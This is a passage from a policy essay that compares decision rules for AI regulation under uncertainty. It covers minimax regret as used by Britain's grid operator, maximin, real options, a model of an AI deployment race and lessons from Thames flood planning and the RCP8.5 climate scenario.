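This is 32% if the severe scenario is ten times as harmful, 14% if it is a thousand times as harmful, and still about 7% if it is a million times as harmful. These figures depend only on how harmful the scenario is, not on the evidence for it. An analyst could therefore strongly influence the level of protection by adding a far-fetched disaster to the list of scenarios.

### Does the system operator still use the rule?

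The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which has taken over National Grid's role, still uses least worst regret to recommend capacity. According to the government's Panel of Technical Experts (2025), NESO departed from its usual practice in 2025 by adding 0.4 GW to the rule's result for the auction held a year before delivery. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026) reports that NESO did so again in 2026, for a total of 5.0 GW, and accepts the addition. The panel also supports NESO's target of 41.4 GW for the auction held four years ahead.

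The addition was necessary because NESO now models more of the uncertainty statistically, which leaves fewer scenarios in the regret calculation. Without it, the one-year-ahead target would have fallen short of the level of security ministers had previously accepted. The legal standard allows an expected three hours of shortage a year, but the Panel of Technical Experts observes that NESO and ministers have in practice preferred a safer level since 2014. The caution in the final figure therefore comes partly from what ministers want, and the rule's result has to be raised when it isn't cautious enough.

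Ministers also make their own changes. For the auctions that followed the 2025 advice, the energy department (DESNZ, 2026) set final targets of 6.3 GW for one year ahead and 39.4 GW for four years ahead, and held back a further 1.0 GW for a later auction. The panel wants NESO to explain how its method will become fully statistical, but as of 2026 there is no clear plan.

The panel also mentions that NESO has a conflict of interest. A blackout would damage its reputation, while others pay for any unnecessary capacity, so it might be expected to lean towards caution. The panel has no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited its position. An AI safety agency that chose its own scenarios would have a similar incentive, and AI companies would have the opposite one.

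NESO's advisers have recommended that it stop using minimax regret for a different task, planning the electricity network. Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, tested the rule on 32 combinations of five possible upgrades. It first selected the combination with all five. When they raised that combination's cost by £10 million (0.04%) in one scenario, the rule selected only four of the upgrades.

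They recommend robust Bayesian analysis, in which the planner tries many sets of probabilities and looks for an option that is best, or nearly best, under most of them. The small cost increase changed the leading option under this method too, but the method also showed that the decision had become close. Before the increase, the old leader was best under 99% of the sets of probabilities. Afterward, it was best under about 42%, and the new leader under 57%. These percentages have the same weakness as counting futures in robust decision making.

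Zachary contributed to most of this criticism, including the advice to NESO, so it doesn't come from several independent groups. But anyone can check the examples and proofs, and the panel's reports separately confirm that the choice of scenarios affects the target.

### Ways to make the rule less fragile

As one remedy, Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each option against the median option in a scenario instead of the best one, because a single extreme option has less influence on a median. In the invented example, building capacity comes out ahead under this version with the original list, with the crash programme added, and with the backfire scenario added as well. In the second case, its largest median regret is 10, only just below the 11 for specific action.

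Planners who cannot give T a probability can still use a weaker judgement, such as that T is no more likely than O. They could then find the highest expected regret each option could have under that limit. With the crash programme on the list, this is 24 for building capacity and 25 for specific action. If planners agreed that T had at most a 30% chance, the figures would be 15.6 and 25, and adding the crash programme would no longer come close to changing the decision. Anderson and Zachary particularly recommend rankings in which planners rate an extreme scenario as less likely than the main scenario it is based on.

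It also helps to report more than the largest regret. Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future*, compared ways for Switzerland to use its wood, manure and other biomass in a net-zero energy system. They calculated regrets in 1,000 scenarios, in millions of Swiss francs a year:

| Strategy | Average regret | Regret exceeded in 10% of scenarios | Largest regret |
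|---|---|---|---|
| Fuels and chemicals | 39 | 115 | 562 |
| Biomethane | 55 | 96 | 677 |
| Biofuel | 59 | 150 | 702 |
| Chemicals | 65 | 197 | 816 |
| Hydrogen | 186 | 351 | 593 |
| Current use, mainly heating | 3,206 | 4,215 | 5,310 |

Of the five new strategies, hydrogen has the second-lowest maximum regret but the highest average regret, so a planner who looked only at maximum regret would think it much better than it usually is. Current use is clearly a mistake, because even its smallest regret, 1,454, is higher than the maximum regret of any of the five. A government that cannot agree on the best AI policy may be able to rule out a bad one in the same way, without first choosing a decision rule. None of the three original options in the invented example is bad enough to rule out this way.

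### The case for maximin in AI regulation

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024), law professor Tokson uses maximin to argue for regulating AI. Tokson was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, against probability estimates for AI catastrophe.

Tokson starts from a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equivalent. He accepts that this is a rough guess, but governments already act on rough guesses about climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. Many scholars of regulation think precaution can be justified when a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. Tokson argues that in such cases policymakers should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. For AI, he thinks that means regulating now rather than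 waiting for better estimates.

Tokson is right that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, but a government can reach that conclusion without maximin. In the invented example, building capacity has a lower expected loss than waiting if T is more than 5.7% likely. Anyone who accepts the experts' 10% must think transformative AI is at least 10% likely to arrive eventually, although a minister planning for the next ten years would need a figure for that period.

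Maximin also requires a judgement about probability, because it applies only when the risk is nontrivial. Without that condition, the rule would justify precautions against any imaginable disaster. Tokson defends the condition by breaking extinction into steps: people build extremely capable AI, it turns out to have goals that conflict with human interests, and it wipes out the species it displaces. He proposes estimating the probability of each step from past events and multiplying the results. Estimates good enough to show that the risk is nontrivial are also good enough to use, with a wide range, in an expected-loss calculation.

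Once the risk passes the test, maximin ignores how likely it is. If T had a 1% chance, maximin would still choose specific action, even though its expected loss would be 25.05, about seven times the 3.47 from building capacity. Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it prevented outweighed the harms, but maximin cannot make that comparison. Palmer and colleagues likewise criticise the rule for ignoring potential gains, and warn that it can lead to poor decisions when the worst case is unlikely.

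The worst outcome might also happen under regulation, as in the backfire scenario. Someone who fears that strict rules would give a hostile state the lead in AI can use maximin to argue against those rules. Tokson defends California's proposed SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements that he calls a small step. In the invented example, a step this small is closer to building capacity than to the stronger action that maximin picks.

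### Whether the rule supports extra weight for transformative AI

Minimax regret gives transformative AI no extra weight for needing early action, a need already reflected in the regret of 70 from waiting. A planner could add weight by multiplying the regrets in T by w, and analysts have proposed a similar version of the rule for Britain's network. Building capacity then has a largest regret of 20w, while specific action stays at 25, so specific action becomes the minimax regret choice when w is above 1.25. These weights don't correspond to probabilities, as Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) point out in *CSNP*, so no evidence could show whether w should be 1.2 or 1.3.

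The rule offers some protection to people who worry about transformative AI. If T is on the list, a sceptic cannot make officials ignore it by calling it improbable. But every other scenario on the list, including the backfire scenario, gets the same protection. People then argue about which scenarios and options to list, and this is still largely an argument about probability, because scenarios are usually left out when they seem too unlikely. Dent and colleagues call the rule's objectivity "illusory" because a scenario can only be in or out.

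The Ottawa exercise's superintelligence scenarios would bias a method that counts futures, but under minimax regret two near-identical scenarios have no more influence than one. Officials should therefore look most closely at the few scenarios and options that produce the largest regrets. They can remove each in turn to see whether the choice changes, and work out which probabilities would justify that choice. In the original example, a minister who follows the rule and builds capacity is acting as if T had a chance of between 5.7% and 52.4%, even though nobody has stated a probability. Someone who puts the chance at 2% or 70% should object to that decision.

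Like the loss table, the regret table treats the decision as final. A government that builds capacity this year can still introduce licensing next year, so building capacity is a better choice than its regret of 20 suggests. Dent and colleagues find it hard to see how the weighted version of the rule could be extended to a series of decisions.

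## Real options: when to act now, prepare or wait

Real options analysis accounts for the chance to decide again after learning more, which the loss and regret tables leave out. The name comes from the stock option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price.

### Why waiting can be worth money

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a company that can build a widget factory for $800. The factory would make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a factory built today is worth $1,100, for a profit of $300. If the company waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $386, even though it loses the first year's sales and may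 never build.

If the company builds today, it gives up an opportunity worth $386, so the full cost of the factory is $800 + $386 = $1,186, which is more than the factory is worth. The benefits of an irreversible step have to cover its own cost plus the value of the option it uses up. The company should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a company should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

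Environmental economists had reached the same idea in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural land, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that their option value has the same form as the one in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's later work on investment:

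option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E is the average over possible futures, and "develop" and "preserve" are the future benefits of each choice. Suppose a road would bring future benefits of 10, while the forest is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 18. The forest's average is 9, so a planner who compares averages builds the road and expects 10. If the planner learns the forest's value before choosing, the expected benefit rises to 14, the average of 10 and 18. The option to wait is therefore worth 4, and building now makes sense only if the road's benefits in the meantime exceed the forest's by more than 4.

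Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are risk-neutral. Planners can still choose the option with the lowest expected loss, as long as they include "wait, then decide" among the options and give it its own expected loss, so that the comparison accounts for option value.

Waiting has this value only if the planner learns something in the meantime. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is doubtful for AI. METR could assess the speed of research at Anthropic because the company let it see internal data. A government with no staff or reporting rules might learn little by waiting another year.

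### Irreversible policies and irreversible harm

The forest example has one irreversible choice. A regulator usually faces two kinds of irreversibility, because its rules may be hard to undo and so may the harm they are meant to prevent. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) treats money sunk into a policy as a reason to wait and lasting damage as a reason to act now.

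His example is a pollutant that factories emit at 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and 2% of the accumulated stock disappears annually. Ending the emissions would cost $2 billion, which nobody could recover. In ten years the government will learn whether the harm is really $10 or $30 a ton. Acting now beats never acting by $0.5 billion, so an ordinary analysis that compared only those two choices would favour acting now. The comparison with waiting ten years looks different:

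| Case | Expected saving from waiting | Expected harm from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| Only 1% of the pollution disappears each year | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| Harm will be $0 or $40 a ton, instead of $10 or $30 | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |

In the last row, surprisingly, a worse possible outcome strengthens the case for waiting. Pindyck explains that the government will adopt the policy in the bad case anyway, so waiting helps only by saving the $2 billion it would have wasted in the good case. This reasoning holds only if the policy would work just as well after ten years, so it fails for a danger that could remove the government's ability to act during the wait, as a loss of control over AI might.

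Pindyck also considers policies that a government can partly reverse. With the original figures, acting now is better if the government could recover at least about 75% of the cost by abandoning the policy after ten years. For AI, this supports rules that expire unless legislators renew them. The International Center for Law & Economics, which uses option value to argue for regulatory restraint, recommends such expiry dates. But expiry dates make rules easier to undo, so they also weaken the case for waiting.

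According to the economist Charles Sims, sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect environmental policy more than irreversible damage does. Which matters more for AI policy probably depends on the measure, because a ministry can reassign expert staff within months, while a licensing law may last for decades.

### Adding a chance of warning to the example

In the invented example, a government that builds capacity loses 50 if transformative AI arrives (T). This figure depends on whether it gets enough warning to use its capacity, for example by passing a licensing law that its lawyers have already drafted. Let w be the chance of such a warning, and suppose the loss is 33 with it and 67 without it. The expected loss in T is then:

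33w + 67(1 − w) = 67 − 34w

When w is 0.5, this gives the original 50. A government that has simply waited still loses 100, because it has nobody to act on a warning and no powers to use. In T, early specific action still loses 30. If progress stays ordinary (O), it loses 25 and building capacity loses 3. Specific action is therefore better than building capacity when:

30p + 25(1 − p) < (67 − 34w)p + 3(1 − p)

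This simplifies to p > 22/(59 − 34w). The same method puts the threshold for building capacity rather than waiting at 3/(36 + 34w).

| Chance of timely warning (w) | Build capacity rather than wait if p is above | Take specific action rather than build capacity if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 6.7% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 4.9% | 66% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 88% |

The chance of a timely warning has little effect on whether the government should build capacity, but a large effect on whether it should go further and introduce licensing now. People who agree about the probability of transformative AI can therefore disagree about licensing because they disagree about how likely a warning is. If two people both put the probability of transformative AI at 45%, one who expects no warning should support immediate licensing, while one who sees a 50% chance of a timely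 warning should prefer to build capacity first.

This is the sound part of the argument for giving transformative AI extra weight. If w falls from 0.5 to 0, the advantage of specific action over capacity in T rises from 20 to 37, which makes T's decision weight in that comparison 1.85 times as large. But setting w at 0 already produces the whole increase, so also multiplying T's weight would count the lack of warning twice.

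A government can also raise w by shortening its lead time. Suppose the warning time is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to four years. If licensing takes three years from the first decision, the government has a 25% chance of getting enough warning. If it drafts the law and hires the staff in advance, cutting the remaining time to one year, that chance rises to 75% and the threshold for immediate licensing rises from 44% to 66%. Preparation can therefore reduce the need for early specific action. It helps less with measures whose lead time a government can't shorten alone, such as a treaty, so the case for starting immediately is strongest for these.

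A ministry that doesn't act this year can also usually act later. Ord's estimate of a 20% chance within five years averages 4% a year. Delaying a three-year project by a year matters mainly if transformative AI arrives in the one year that only the earlier start would have covered. The ministry should weigh that 4% chance against the costs it would save and what it would learn by waiting, and repeat the comparison a year later.

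### What false alarms change

So far the example has assumed that the government never acts on a false warning. Suppose instead that, in O, there is a chance f that it mistakes ordinary progress for the start of T and takes specific action, which raises its loss from 3 to 25. The expected loss from building capacity in O is then 3 + 22f, or 7.4 if f is 20%. With w at 0.5, building capacity is now the best choice only when the probability of T is between 13% and 47%, compared with 5.7% to 52% before. False alarms therefore make both waiting and immediate specific action more attractive relative to building capacity.

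Officials can usually get more warning only by accepting more false alarms. Suppose a more sensitive system raises w from 50% to 80% but also raises f from 0 to 20%. This reduces the expected loss only if the probability of T is above 30%. If that probability is 10%, the expected loss of building capacity rises from 7.7 to 10.6, which is more than the loss of 10 from waiting. A government that would panic at every new AI model might do better without the extra powers, unless it could quickly reverse its response.

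### Does a government already have the option to wait?

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, presents option value as a reason not to pass AI bills. Rinehart argues that regulators can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know more. He thinks that when technology moves faster than law, it is often better to wait and see where problems arise than to hurry the law along, which is the usual response. He adds that America already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection and product recall powers.

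This is a good argument against detailed rules for problems nobody yet understands, but a weaker one against measures that would help the government learn. Rinehart writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but officials may need new reporting rules to detect anything inside a private laboratory. He also assumes that the government can still act effectively after waiting. In the invented example, waiting loses 100 in T because that assumption is false. If existing powers could cut the loss to 52, waiting would be better than building capacity at any probability below 60%. Someone who accepts Rinehart's conclusion should therefore be able to say which existing power officials would use in an emergency and how long they would need to use it.

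The policy writer Dean Ball is more concerned about locking in bad rules. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, he explains why he opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have written computing power thresholds into law, and Ball thinks they were outdated even before the veto. He suspected that dangerous biological and cyber capabilities were coming, but wasn't confident enough about their timing or form to support a new law.

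Ball had publicly promised to change his position if AI models learned to reflect on their work and correct their mistakes. OpenAI's o1 convinced him that they had, and a year later he supported SB 53, the bill's successor. He used a real option as it should be used, by stating in advance what evidence would change his mind and acting on it when it came. But he could use the option because legislators happened to introduce another bill. Ball expects AI politics to become coarser and more populist. One reader replied that inaction during a critical period also locks society into a path, and that good policies may be harder to pass by the time everyone knows what they are.

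In the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) treat a rule as an investment that the government can delay, or adopt and later expand, revise or abandon. They think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be close to existential, but should monitor the results and reopen decisions when the evidence changes.

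A modest rule that produces information can leave a government with more choices than having no rule. But the options to revise or abandon the rule are worth little if legislators never use them. If the government in the invented example could reassign its licensing staff in O and expected no warning, the threshold for specific action would fall to 24%. The case for early licensing is strongest when the rule is easy to undo and the harm is hard to reverse.

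### Radical optionality

The fullest argument for preparing comes from Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI. They want governments to avoid overregulating now while building the capacity to regulate well later, and they start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Its abilities, benefits and risks, and the best way to govern it, are all profoundly uncertain.
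3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
4. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

The fourth assumption separates them from Rinehart. In their view a government doesn't have a useful option to regulate until it has paid for one. They would pay "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital", and they claim that their measures would put only negligible burdens on AI companies. Their own discussion is more qualified:

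| Measure | What it involves | Possible cost to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to government | Confidential test results, security measures and incidents | Burdensome if officials ask for too much |
| Transparency rules | Published safety policies | Exposure of trade secrets; conflicting state rules |
| Audits | Outside checks that safety plans are adequate and that companies follow them | Heavier than reporting; access to sensitive information |
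| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation for reporting serious dangers to government | Frivolous lawsuits; leaks of trade secrets |
| Laboratory security | Voluntary standards, perhaps required for federal contracts | Compliance costs for contractors |
| Flexible rules | Definitions that agencies can update; rules that apply only after a trigger | Less certainty about who will be covered |
| Limits on federal preemption | No blanket ban on state AI laws before federal rules exist | A possible patchwork of state rules |
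| Testing, hiring and information sharing | More money for public testing bodies; a reserve corps of experts | Little, since taxpayers would pay |

The claim is convincing for the lightest measures. Winter and Bullock write that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have had about five companies each send the government one email every few months. None of them objected to the basic idea during the consultation, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes. But the tests and security work described in an email cost much more than sending it. The rule adds little if a company already does that work, and if it makes the company do more, both the cost and the benefit are higher.

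Calling the cost "negligible" has less support for audits and security standards, because Winter and Bullock do not estimate what compliance would cost. LawAI's own announcement, *Radical Optionality* (2026), makes the more defensible claim that such policies need not impose "significant costs on innovation". Even small costs matter if transformative AI is fairly unlikely. In the invented example, building capacity beats waiting by 2.3 at a 10% probability and with w at 0.5. If its cost in both scenarios were 2.3 higher than the table assumes, it would be no better than waiting.

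The same arithmetic counts against nearly unlimited spending. Winter and Bullock argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted, a 5% chance of some positive impact would justify the spending many times over. That depends on the size of the impact. If T has a 10% chance, and a measure has a 5% chance of reducing the loss in T by 1, its expected benefit is 0.005. The loss at stake may well be much greater than 100, but a finance ministry still needs to know how much each measure would reduce it. Bullock (2026) writes that the argument is overwhelmingly strong even if there is only a small chance of transformative AI. In the example, that chance has to be at least 4.3%, even if a warning is certain.

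The greatest harm to innovation may come from how governments use their new capacity. Critics worry that regulators who are able to intervene will start imagining problems that call for it, and Bullock admits that he can't promise they won't. In the example, a 20% chance of acting on a false alarm adds 4.4 to the loss in O, more than the 3 that the capacity itself adds. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should oversee the agencies, and that most of their measures give governments information rather than power.

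Information and staff are useful in an emergency only if the government has the legal power to act. Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers because governments might abuse them, and they note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A well-informed agency could see the danger coming and still have to wait for legislation. The best remedy on their list is rules with triggers, which legislators pass in advance but which apply only under stated conditions. These rules also limit abuse better than general emergency powers, because the legislature decides beforehand what the agency may do and when.

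Winter and Bullock disagree with Ball about how to avoid outdated rules, although they all use SB 1047 as an example. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Ball saw the bill's thresholds as a reason to wait for better evidence. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition of a covered model, and they accept that this gives unelected officials more power. Their approach is better if the main uncertainty is which models to cover, but waiting is better if it is still unclear whether the rule should exist.

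### When competition removes the value of waiting

All these arguments assume that whoever waits can still act later. Pindyck's widget company would lose its chance by waiting if a rival were about to enter a market with room for only one factory. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the AI race as such a case. Two identical players, neither averse to risk, compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. The winner takes nearly everything, but if the system is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe.

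Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the system is safe, D the cost of catastrophe to each player, I the cost of deploying and S the loser's share of the prize. The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys first once leading is better than following. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when Tan sets them equal. The prize at which the race ends in deployment is:

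V = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

This threshold doesn't contain D, so a worse catastrophe doesn't delay deployment. Suppose I is 10, D is 200, π is 80% and the loser gets nothing. Players deploy once the prize reaches 12.5, but the leader's payoff is positive only above 62.5, and deployment benefits the two players together only above 112.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 62.5 the "suicide region". At a prize of 40, the leader expects to lose 18 but deploys anyway, because the follower expects to lose 40.

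The race gets worse if each player thinks its own system is safer. If a player thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first seems to prevent an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. In this version, a larger D makes players deploy sooner.

Much of the result depends on the assumptions. The follower's payoff assumes that the rival has already deployed, so players never compare deploying with both holding back. Tan defends this on the grounds that the race is already under way, and contrasts it with a RAND model in which players choose beforehand whether to race. Mutual restraint can be stable in that model if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan also sets the two payoffs equal at the moment of deployment and doesn't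 price the option to wait, leaving that to future research. The model therefore shows what happens if a rival will deploy whenever a player waits, but not how often that is true.

Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the model applies to anyone deciding whether to deploy, including rival companies. A regulator's decision is different because it doesn't win the prize by regulating first. If it oversees both players, it also has to count the harm to each, so D stays in its calculation. A national government is partly in the players' position, because it may fear that its rules will help a foreign rival, but it can still change the payoffs of the companies it regulates in ways they can't.

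Tan proposes two such changes. One is to make developers deposit money that they lose if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. Fully correcting the incentive would take a deposit of 2D. Tan admits that nobody could pay this if D is the cost of global ruin, though smaller deposits would still help. The other change is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, which would have to be 44% with the figures above. Reliable monitoring could also restore the value of waiting while a rival is clearly far behind, but it might set off a sprint once the rival gets close.

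Developers may not slow down when the danger becomes clearer, which would leave regulators less time to respond to a warning. Tan predicts that even a serious AI accident would not stop the race unless it led governments to impose liability or prize sharing. A government could impose either quickly only if it had drafted the rules beforehand.

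## Climate planning: how extreme scenarios have been used and misused

Climate planners have long had to prepare for dangers that may arrive early, late or never, using measures that take decades to build. In 1953 a North Sea storm surge flooded the Thames estuary. The Thames Barrier, built in response, opened in 1984 after decades of argument, design and construction. Its engineers expected it to last until 2030, so in 2002 the Environment Agency, which runs it, started work on the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, a replacement strategy for the rest of the century.

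### A worst case that nobody built for

The planners' central figure was a 90 cm rise in the river's highest water levels by 2100. This figure includes storm surges as well as average sea level. According to REF's *Assessing the effect of climate change on the flood risk to London*, they also considered a rise of 4.2 metres after a scientific conference in 2005. Climate models at the time left out some of the ways ice sheets can collapse, so experts estimated the largest plausible rise from each known source and added the estimates together.

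According to Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, the planners used the 4.2-metre figure to decide how large a rise to consider, but did not design anything to withstand it. They then listed the levels at which their approach would have to change. Improving the existing barrier would be enough for a rise of up to about 2.3 metres. At 4.2 metres, London would need a barrage, a permanent dam with locks for ships. At 5 metres, it would be hard to protect the city in its present form.

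The planners then found that the early steps towards each solution were the same. Whether the water rose by 90 cm or 4.2 metres, the sensible first move was to maintain and raise the existing walls, and the routes diverged only after the rise passed about 50 cm. In the terms of the loss table, the extreme scenario had almost no decision weight in the choice of what to build first, because no other first step did better in that scenario. Later modelling cut the extreme figure from 4.2 metres to 2.7, and the near-term recommendations stayed the same.

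The extreme scenario does matter to a different decision, whether to keep land free. A new barrier would probably stand further downstream, where demand for land is high. The Environment Agency has not chosen a site, so it plans to secure rights to land for every option, ready for 2050. These rights are a real option, worth their price mainly because the present barrier could fail early or by a wide margin.

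Reeder and Ranger call the method "scenario neutral" because its decisions don't require knowing how likely each scenario is. That is right for the first steps, where the answer did not depend on probabilities, but not for the whole plan. The planners recommended a preferred route after comparing the costs and benefits of each under the most likely rate of change. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* likewise rejects a barrier with a second set of gates for now because current projections can't justify the expense, although it expects London to need one by 2120.

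### Decision points and what the first review changed

The planners worked out when each decision was due by estimating when the water would reach the level at which a measure was needed, then subtracting the measure's lead time. If the sea rises faster than expected, the decision is due earlier, but the level at which the measure is needed stays the same.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline now |
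|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier, some by 30–60 cm | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise some walls upstream by about 50 cm | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the chosen barrier option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* summarises the first full review, which set the current deadlines. The agency brought the choice of barrier forward by ten years because it concluded that planning and approval would take longer. The date at which London will need the barrier did not change. The agency also raised its estimate of planning time for the walls downstream from 5 years to between 10 and 15, and officials could not have detected either change by monitoring sea level alone.

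The upstream deadline moved 15 years earlier because of wear on the barrier. Each closure takes time away from maintenance, and Brand and Haigh report in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that closures must average no more than 50 a year for the barrier to stay reliable. Their simulations of future tides, surges and forecasting errors led the agency to choose the earlier date. Higher walls upstream allow the agency to let more high tides through.

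The Environment Agency's press release on the new plan blamed accelerating sea-level rise, while *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reported that the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan had expected. Both can be true, because the original planners had allowed for an acceleration. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives an average rise of 3.6 mm a year from 1990 to 2018, compared with 1.43 mm a year from 1911 to 2018. The planners were less accurate about how often the gates would have to close.

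The Greenwich Wire (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported in August 2026 that Environment Agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. If it took that long, the government would have to decide between 2020 and 2030. That deadline either passed up to six years ago or is at most four years away, whereas the published plan allows fourteen more years. The officials also expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

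The Thames plan is probably the best-known example of planning with signposts and triggers. Its planners have had excellent data, but they may still miss a decision point, because a measure with a 30-year lead time leaves little room for a forecast that is 10 or 20 years too optimistic. An AI plan that relies on triggers also needs a margin for forecast error. If a licensing system takes three years to set up and the forecast of when it will be needed could be wrong by two years, the trigger should come five years before the expected date.

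Even so, monitoring and revising a plan can prevent many failures without more early spending. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) tested a Californian water agency's 25-year plan against 200 futures. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them, meaning that costs ended up at least 20% above the best estimate. The analysts then kept the same early steps but had the agency compare expected supply and demand every five years and respond if the gap grew too large. Failures fell to about 30. Adding more water recycling and storage at the start reduced them only slightly further, to 25. As in the port study, the counts are not probabilities, but they suggest that most of the improvement came from monitoring and responding. This approach works for a water agency because shortages develop over years.

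### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The Thames planners always described their extreme case as unlikely, and a more recent British study does the same. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports that the study projects a sea level rise around Britain of 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300, with a separate "reasonable worst-case scenario" of more than 15 metres. Giving both figures separately makes it clear that the second is not a forecast. Climate researchers were much less successful at keeping that distinction clear for an emissions scenario called RCP8.5.

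Around 2010 researchers prepared four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) so that climate modellers could all run the same experiments. Each is named for the extra heating it reaches in 2100, in watts per square metre, so RCP8.5 was the hottest. It assumed a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy, and its emissions lay near the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature. The wide spread between pathways helped modellers, because the effects of strong heating are easier to separate from natural variation in the weather.

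RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four scenarios designed as a world without climate policy. Researchers needed such a world for comparison to show what emission cuts would achieve, and many called it "business as usual". The phrase can mean a condition, "no new policy", or a forecast, "what will happen if we carry on". Readers encountered it as a forecast in thousands of studies of crops, floods and heat, and in news reports about them.

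In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the practice of calling RCP8.5 "business as usual". Reaching RCP8.5 would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which is more than some estimates of all recoverable coal. Policies already in place were expected to lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. Hausfather and Peters objected mainly to the label, and accepted the scenario as a way of exploring unlikely, high-risk futures. They also warned that exaggerating the likely warming encourages defeatism by making it look harder to avoid than it is.

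*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, by Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy (2020), is the best-known defence of the pathway. They found that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of RCP8.5, and argued that it remained the most useful pathway for planning up to about 2050. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match owed much to land-use emissions, while fossil-fuel emissions were falling behind the pathway. The critics have the better case on the likely course of energy use. But the dispute may matter little to a mayor choosing the height of a flood wall for 2045, because the pathways differ much less by mid-century than by 2100.

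A stronger reason to keep a hot scenario is that warming depends on more than emissions. If the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the central estimate, or if thawing soils release a lot of carbon, moderate emissions could produce temperatures that most models reach only under RCP8.5. A water company can therefore test whether its reservoirs would cope with 4°C of warming without assuming a fivefold increase in coal, but it needs to describe the test by its temperature rather than by energy policies that are probably wrong.

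Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the newest scenario set for the next round of international climate modelling. It still includes a high case, but with lower emissions than RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5. Modellers had used RCP8.5 for well over a decade. The designers now consider the old levels implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions.

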